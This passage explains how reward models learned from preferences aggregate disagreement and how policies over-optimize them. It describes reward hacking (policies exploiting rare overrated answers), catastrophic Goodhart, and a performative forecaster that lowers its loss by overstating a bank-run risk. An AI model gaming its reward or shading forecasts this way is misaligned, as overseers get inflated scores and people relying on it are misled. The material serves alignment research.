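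$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The rescaling constant $Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

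The policy's departures from the reference model now serve as a reward model. In the earlier example with three answers, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta=1$ moved the probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards minus a constant.

DPO saves developers from training a separate reward model and from running reinforcement learning, which is often unstable. Its drawback, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), is that it learns only from the answers in its dataset, so it needs comparisons that cover everything the policy might write. Suppose the dataset contains only comparisons in which B is preferred to A. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 has a DPO loss of 0.15, compared with 0.69 for the reference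 model. The loss is lower even though B is half as likely as under the reference model, because A's probability fell by a larger factor. Most of the probability went to C, which isn't in the dataset. During reinforcement learning, the policy would have produced C and the reward model would have scored it, although the reward model may be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from.

The KL penalty is also weaker in DPO, because it shapes the optimum but doesn't restrain the policy during training. If every annotator prefers B to A, the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. A reward model's loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, but the rewards are still finite when the KL penalty is later applied. One variant of DPO trains toward a fixed gap instead, and another adds an explicit KL penalty on answers that the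 policy writes during training.

### What the reward means when people disagree

A reward model usually learns from many people at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that the fitted reward combines their preferences by ranking answers in order of *Borda count*, a measure named after an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

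Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the lowest loss, a small change in $r(y)$ makes no difference, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))]=\mathbb{E}_z[P(y\succ z)],$$

where $z$ is a random alternative. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$, and it rises with $r(y)$. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

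*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, so red gets the highest reward even though three of the five people like blue best.

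| Comparison | Share of voters | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model matches each colour's average win rate but gets every individual comparison wrong. Without green, blue would win. Reward training can then magnify the error. If the reference model gives red and blue equal probability, training with a KL coefficient of 0.05 makes red about 450 times as likely as blue.

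People can also exploit the rule. If the three blue supporters claimed to prefer green to red, red's score would fall to 4 and blue would win.

Red can be the better choice. Suppose everyone values their favourite colour at 1, and the two red supporters value blue at 0. If the blue supporters value red at 0.9, the average utility is 0.94 for red and 0.60 for blue. If they value red at only 0.1, red's average falls to 0.46 and blue is better, even though the rankings are the same. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, which some people consider a virtue and others a bias towards blandness.

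*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO also follows Borda count, and gives an example of the resulting blandness. A third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have higher average utility than medium ones, but DPO favours medium ones because they win 50.3% of their comparisons.

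Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking does match average utility if people's disagreements are equally large and independent for every answer. Their main example breaks this condition. A college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave this information out, even though it only mildly annoys most customers and may determine whether a poorer student can afford to go.

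### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost this way in the worst case. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 5 means that some population would get only a fifth of the average utility it could have had.

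In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. Here $\beta$ measures how sharply choices follow utility and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. If $\beta=10$, a person picks the better of two answers about 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and almost always when they differ by 1. The table gives the bounds for large $\beta$ and unlimited comparisons.

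| Method | Free to choose any policy | Limited to policies near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without any limit if the pairs are not drawn independently |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

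*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy so that people prefer its answers at least as often as those of any rival policy. Even this method cannot avoid a distortion of $\beta/2$, because comparisons do not contain enough information.

Suppose that $\beta=10$ and that 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and the others at 0.05. The first group almost always chooses A. The second group's preference is so weak that it still chooses A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. But A's average utility is 0.20, while that of the others is 0.04. The comparisons would have looked the same if another answer had been the minority's favourite, so no method can identify A from the comparisons. With many answers to choose from, a method will almost certainly pick one with a fifth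 of A's average utility.

The minority cares 20 times as much as the majority, but its preference shifts a comparison only about four times as far from 50%. Choice probabilities cannot go above 100%, so a very strong preference raises them little more than a fairly strong one does. More data of the same kind does not help, but many labelled comparisons from each person would, because a developer could then fit the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately. This would still assume that everybody has the same $\beta$. If $\beta$ varied, somebody who chose carelessly would look like somebody who cared less.

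RLHF does worst when it is kept near a reference model, because it may then have to choose between answers that are rarely compared with each other in its data. Again let $\beta=10$. Suppose one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and everything else at 0, and everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. If people were asked to choose between A and B, 73% would choose A. But if nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C, the rewards of A and B depend on how often each beats C. Both almost never do, but B does so slightly more often because a few people value it highly, so it gets the higher reward. If the reference model hardly ever writes C, the KL limit leaves a choice between A and B, and RLHF chooses B, whose average utility is 500 times lower than A's.

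This example is extreme because C has to make up more than 99.99% of the answers people compare. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model, as they often do. Distortion also doesn't measure how well RLHF works for typical populations. But the problem extends beyond training chatbots, since the leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes.

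### Changing the weights

The simplest proposals keep the single reward and change how much each comparison counts. An answer's Borda count depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In the colour example, red wins if green makes up more than 20% of the sampled answers, and blue wins if green makes up less. Shirali and colleagues give a case in which raising one answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of two others. They found the same sensitivity in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase.

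Language models make this problem worse by writing the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang solved it by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Ten paraphrases then share the weight of one answer, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that adding a near-copy barely changes the other rewards. The guarantee depends on a good measure of how similar two answers are. It also does not ensure that the majority's choice wins. If red, green and blue each get a third of the weight, red wins no matter how often the sampler repeats an answer.

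A different adjustment does select blue. Many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win, which is two for blue, one for red and none for green. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

Real reward models also have limited flexibility, which can lead them to rank answers against even a unanimous vote. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with one voter and a reward model that cannot produce arbitrarily large gaps between rewards. Two of three answers are very similar, and the third is far from both. Getting the distant comparisons right by a wide margin lowers the loss much more than ordering the similar pair correctly, so the best fit gets that pair backwards.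 Disagreement among several voters limits the gaps in the same way.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. Choosing the comparisons more carefully can restore unanimity for reward models that are linear in an answer's features, when the comparisons are equally spread over all directions and all span the same distance. Majority preferences can still lose even in this idealized case. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces loss minimization with constraints that require the rewards to satisfy unanimous and majority preferences, which works whenever some reward function satisfies them all.

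### Keeping people apart

The distortion argument is a reason to record who made each choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person instead of one can be enough to identify the whole range of preferences in a population. A developer could then maximize average utility, or a fairer measure that gives more weight to people who are worse off.

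Shirali and colleagues find that DPO can use such information only partly. Pairs of comparisons by the same person allow an approximate correction. If every type of user judges every pair, a DPO-style loss can find the policy with the highest average utility, but they prove that any such loss that does so must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They conclude that developers who want to use all the data need separate reward models, which take more computation to train and more storage.

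Developers often have no record of who made each comparison or what standard they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. The range is wide where the comparisons conflict. They tested the model on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. It also shows how often its scores matched people's judgments about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

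| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of their score range nearly halved the errors on harmful prompts and lowered performance on helpfulness by two percentage points. The gain came from that caution, since the same model had a 32.1% error rate on harmful prompts, worse than the ordinary model's, when answers were judged by their average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

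A chatbot could also learn a separate reward for each user, so nobody would have to compromise on the length of summaries. Halpern and colleagues note the risk that this would narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Personal rewards also cannot settle questions where one user's wishes affect other people.

### Choosing by lottery

Sometimes no single reward can fit a population's choices. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers where two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit each comparison, the preferred answer's reward must be higher by $\ln 2$, so A's reward would have to exceed itself by $3\ln 2$, which is impossible. They show that a more detailed representation of the answers helps a reward model tell them apart but also exposes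 more of these cycles. In their experiments, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose *maximal lotteries*, which choose a probability for each answer instead of a score:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery gives it probability 1, so the five voters get blue. In the cycle, each answer gets probability 1/3. Nash learning from human feedback approximates this lottery by training a policy against versions of itself.

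The case for this approach is strong if the comparisons are anonymous. The approach has the lowest possible distortion and keeps this guarantee under a KL penalty. It would choose A in the example where RLHF chose B, because it compares the two answers directly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind to satisfy the main conditions of Arrow's theorem. The theorem shows that no rule without chance can satisfy them all. In controlled experiments, their method followed majorities and handled cycles better than standard RLHF.

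But a majority can outvote people who have much more at stake. If 80% of customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, the lottery never picks an answer that mentions them. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of an answer can affect the lottery, although exact copies do not.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that all these methods are wrong to target preferences, which people construct from reasons and values, such as honesty or health. In their view, a record of choices leaves those reasons out, so it gives little guidance about new situations, where the same values might favour a different choice.

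A utility function also requires that people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone choosing between a poor life in a democracy and a secure life without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, yet not consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had such gaps in their preferences. Preferences also change, sometimes because people have adapted to addictive or oppressive surroundings, and satisfying the new preferences may not be good for them.

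Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when developers ask annotators which answer is more harmless, the annotators are judging the answers against a standard, so adding up their replies does not measure anybody's welfare. If most annotators do not notice a demeaning stereotype, a majority vote will count it as harmless. Even if most users said they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, that would not settle whether it should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train an assistant to meet standards for its role, negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant would still learn what each user wants, but when a choice is hard, it would help the user understand the options without claiming to know which is best.

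They accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Their paper argues for the alternative but does not test it. Some developers already train models on written principles, but they still have to combine conflicting judgements, because one answer can be more helpful but less honest than another. Hollender and Kraiczy's proofs also apply here, with principles in place of voters. A reward model trained on comparisons can score an answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

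## Why an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons it was not trained on. But reinforcement learning then searches for answers with high predicted reward, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A reward model that is accurate on the test can therefore still lead the policy to bad answers.

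### From a small error to a bad policy

The problem arises in four steps:

1. The reference model writes answers, and people compare them.
2. The reward model learns to predict those comparisons. Its average error depends mostly on answers that the reference model writes often.
3. Reinforcement learning makes answers with a high predicted reward more probable, including rare ones that the reward model overrates.
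4. The policy now often writes answers that the reference model hardly ever wrote, so the average error from step 2 no longer describes the policy's answers.

Suppose the reference model gives one worthless answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10 points. If the reward model scores every other answer correctly, its average error on the reference model's answers is 0.001 points. About one in 5,000 comparisons between those answers would include the worthless one.

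Suppose also that all the other answers have a reward of zero. A policy that always gave the worthless answer would have a predicted reward of 10, and its KL divergence from the reference model would be ln 10,000, or about 9.21. With a KL coefficient of $\beta$, the move pays if

$$10-9.21\,\beta>0,$$

which is true whenever $\beta$ is below about 1.09. Rarity offers little protection, because the average error shrinks in proportion to the answer's probability while the KL cost grows only with the logarithm. If the answer were 100 times rarer, the average error would fall to 0.00001, but the move would still pay for any $\beta$ below 0.72.

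We now add a good answer with a true reward of 3, which the reference model gives 10% of the time and the reward model scores correctly. The table shows the best policy under the KL penalty.

| $\beta$ | Good answer | Overrated answer | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.01% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 33% | 1% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 1.25 | 48% | 13% | 2.73 | 1.44 |
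| 1 | 39% | 43% | 5.49 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 9.99 | 0.002 |

As the penalty weakens, the predicted reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then falls almost to zero. Researchers call this decline *over-optimization*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

### What a low error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term *error-regret mismatch* for a reward model that has a low error on its data but produces a policy with high regret. They scale regret so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1. Let $D$ be the distribution of situations and actions in the data, $R$ the true reward and $\hat R$ the reward model. For an error limit $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, they call $D$ *safe* if every reward model with

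$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_D\,|\hat R-R|}{\text{range of }R}\le\varepsilon$$

leads to a regret below $L$ when a policy maximizes it.

Their positive theorem applies if $D$ gives every action in every situation some probability. For any $L$ above zero, there is then an $\varepsilon$ above zero that makes $D$ safe. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a value that is small enough. For a policy that answers a single prompt, it simplifies to

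$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_a D(a),$$

where $\min_a D(a)$ is the probability of the rarest answer. If that is 1 in 10,000 and regret must stay below 10%, the average error has to be less than about 7 millionths of the reward range. A chatbot can write answers that are far rarer than this, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

The negative theorem shows that, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, $D$ is not safe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and uses only actions that together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can give those actions the maximum reward and be correct about everything else. Its average error is then below $\varepsilon$, yet the bad policy is optimal for it.

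Sometimes no data distribution is safe. If the error limit is $\varepsilon$ and there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no actions in common, the data cannot cover them all. With an error limit of 1%, for example, 100 styles of harmful answer are enough, because at least one must make up 1% of the data or less. Fluri's example of a rare style is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

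Penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference model does not remove the problem. With such a penalty, a low enough error in the reward model guarantees only that the policy has less regret than the reference model, provided that the reference model is not already optimal for the penalized objective. For a fixed error, the reward model can still produce a bad policy. Standard RLHF trains the reward model on comparisons between the reference model's own answers and uses a KL penalty. The same failure can occur there if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference model writes rarely enough. How rare it must be depends on the strength of the penalty.

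In the table, the best policy gives the overrated answer 1% of the time when $\beta=2$. If the reward model overrated that answer by 30 points instead of 10, the best policy would give it 99.6% of the time, even though the average error would still be only 0.003.

These worst-case theorems show that a harmful reward model can meet the error limit, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice come from such reward models.

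### Heavy and light tails

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the predicted reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the utility and $X$ the error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

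Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The normal distribution has light tails, while returns on shares have heavy ones.

If the predicted reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To build one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all answers with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, at a KL cost of roughly

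$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

Suppose $c=10$ and the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the probability of answers with rewards above the threshold from one in a billion to 1%, and its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15. With a threshold of 100,000, the divergence is 0.0024. If the probability instead fell as $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 at either threshold.

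If utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model has almost the same average utility as the reference model. Its reward can still be enormous, even though people gain almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that such policies exist, but training may find other high-scoring policies instead.

If the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected utility without limit. For example, if both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in predicted reward is a real gain in utility.

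This result requires the errors to be independent of utility. In the earlier table, no error is larger than 10, so the tails are light, but the only error is on a worthless answer. It is also not enough for errors to average zero at every level of utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on answers with utilities between −1 and 1. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2, almost all answers with extremely high rewards are ordinary ones that the reward model overrates.

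To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. They compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly a tail falls. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's for the Llama texts, but the distribution of Starling's rewards for random tokens was ambiguous.

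Random samples seldom reach the extremes, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. The scores from these reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

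In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards and scored it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

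A penalty based on *Rényi divergence* gave steadier results. Rényi divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes an answer many times more probable. In the example with a threshold of 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5.

### Over-optimization in experiments

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on up to 90,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller models and scored the answers with the gold one. They tried both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the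 highest predicted reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ reward peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000.

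Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimization, and their gold rewards peaked at about the same KL divergence.

If the errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, quality would not have declined, because a fixed share of every gain in reward would have been a real improvement. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the errors in these experiments depended on quality, and that overrated answers tended to be bad.

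Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward.

More recent work examines how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

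$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data describe at most $2M$ answers, and the expected value of the best of $2M$ draws from a normal distribution grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain from the data by only 37%.

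Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and $M$ explained 57.1%. The results clearly show diminishing returns but barely distinguish the first two formulas. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training new policies.

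In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether more accurate reward models train better policies. They trained language models to write stories. The reward models were judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which chose between pairs of stories written by the policy being trained. Some judges reasoned before choosing, and others answered immediately. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the judges' training data and rated the policies.

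On stories written by people, the judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered immediately, at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

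More training could also make a judge less useful. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time than it did after further training, when it agreed 82.3% of the time. In another comparison, a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 but ended at 501. A policy trained with the same judge before its special training, when it was only about 60% accurate, ended at 542.

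The gold judge is imperfect. In one run, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line. A different judge preferred stories from the immediate-answer side in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. The experiment shows that accuracy on a fixed dataset poorly predicts how a policy will score, even when the same gold judge is used for both, but it does not show which policy people would prefer.

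### Stopping early

Stopping training when utility peaks avoids the decline, but developers can recognize the peak only if they have a better measure of utility than the reward they are training on. The peak's timing also varies. With the same reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) reports 30,400 tests on small artificial tasks with imperfect rewards. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell. The paper's explanation is geometric. Training moves the policy in a direction that raises the imperfect reward until it reaches a limit on what is possible. The policy then has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In simple environments, stopping before any turn that could lower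 the true reward guarantees that training does not reduce it, but this requires an upper bound on how far the imperfect reward differs from the true one.

A KL penalty works much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that it made the gold reward stop changing sooner, but did not increase the gold reward available at a given KL divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward. A strong penalty can also prevent real improvement. In Raychev and colleagues' tests with a judge that answered immediately, reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

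### Doubting uncertain rewards

Developers can also lower the reward of answers about which the reward model is uncertain, an approach known as *pessimism*. An ordinary reward model gives one score and no measure of uncertainty, so they often train several, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement as a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for combining the scores:

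$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the possible rewards and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. If three reward models score an answer 10, 1 and 1, the result is 3.2 with $\beta=10$ and 1.4 with $\beta=1$. A large $\beta$ gives nearly the average score, which is 4, and a small one nearly the lowest. The formula is therefore most cautious when the KL penalty is weakest. But it offers no protection against a mistake that all the reward models share, which is likely if they learned from the same data.

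Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) measured unfamiliarity instead. They trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they penalized those answers by subtracting a multiple of its error from the reward. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows accuracy with the best number of sampled answers, then with 512.

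| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. But on two of the three tests, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that using the reward model made the selection of answers worse there. This kind of pessimism would also penalize an unusual answer that really was better.

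*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a penalty related to the Rényi divergence of order 2 and proves that, with this penalty, sampling more answers does not cause over-optimization. Yu and colleagues object that such a penalty treats all departures from typical answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

Pessimism can also fail when a model moves from training on a fixed dataset to training on its own new answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training in the first stage can increase the exploitation of reward errors in the second.

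### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers can address the change of distribution directly by collecting new comparisons of the policy's own answers. In the earlier example with $\beta=1$, the policy gives the overrated answer 43% of the time, so people comparing its answers would soon discover the mistake. The corrected reward model may still overrate some other rare answer, so developers have to repeat the process.

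Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold reward became negative at KL divergences above about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was little better than using only the latest one. Taking their lowest score helped more when the reward models were larger.

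Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth under every method. Policies that had over-optimized were hard to repair, even with a better reward model. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, but it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead proposes small updates to the reward model throughout training, using information from the current policy, so that the reward model can adapt before the policy has moved far.

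## Predictions that change what they predict

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, cites inflation forecasts, which change how people spend, and crime forecasts, which change where police patrol. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. A forecaster can score better on them by making the world easier to predict, whether or not that benefits anyone.

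### A bank run with three honest forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints a probability of $p$, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Printing a forecast of 50% makes the probability 47.6%, so the forecast is wrong once people have read it. A forecast $p$ is *self-fulfilling*, or a *fixed point*, if printing it makes the probability $p$, so that $f(p)=p$. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-fulfilling forecasts as the honest ones, because they match what the forecaster believes after making them.

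| Printed forecast | Actual chance of a run | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.061 | 0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | Infinite |

An honest 10% and an honest 90% have the same loss, although depositors would much prefer the first. The forecast with the lowest loss is 100% under the Brier loss and about 97% under the log loss. Both overstate the risk and make a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

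The expected Brier loss shows why. It is the sum of two terms:

$$f(p)\,(1-f(p))+(p-f(p))^2.$$

The first is the uncertainty of the event, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. If the forecaster moves slightly above an honest 90%, the penalty hardly changes, because the square of a small number is tiny. But the uncertainty falls at a steady rate as the run becomes more likely, so a little exaggeration lowers the total. This doesn't happen if the forecast has no influence at that point, or if the honest forecast is exactly 50%, where a small change in the probability hardly affects the uncertainty.

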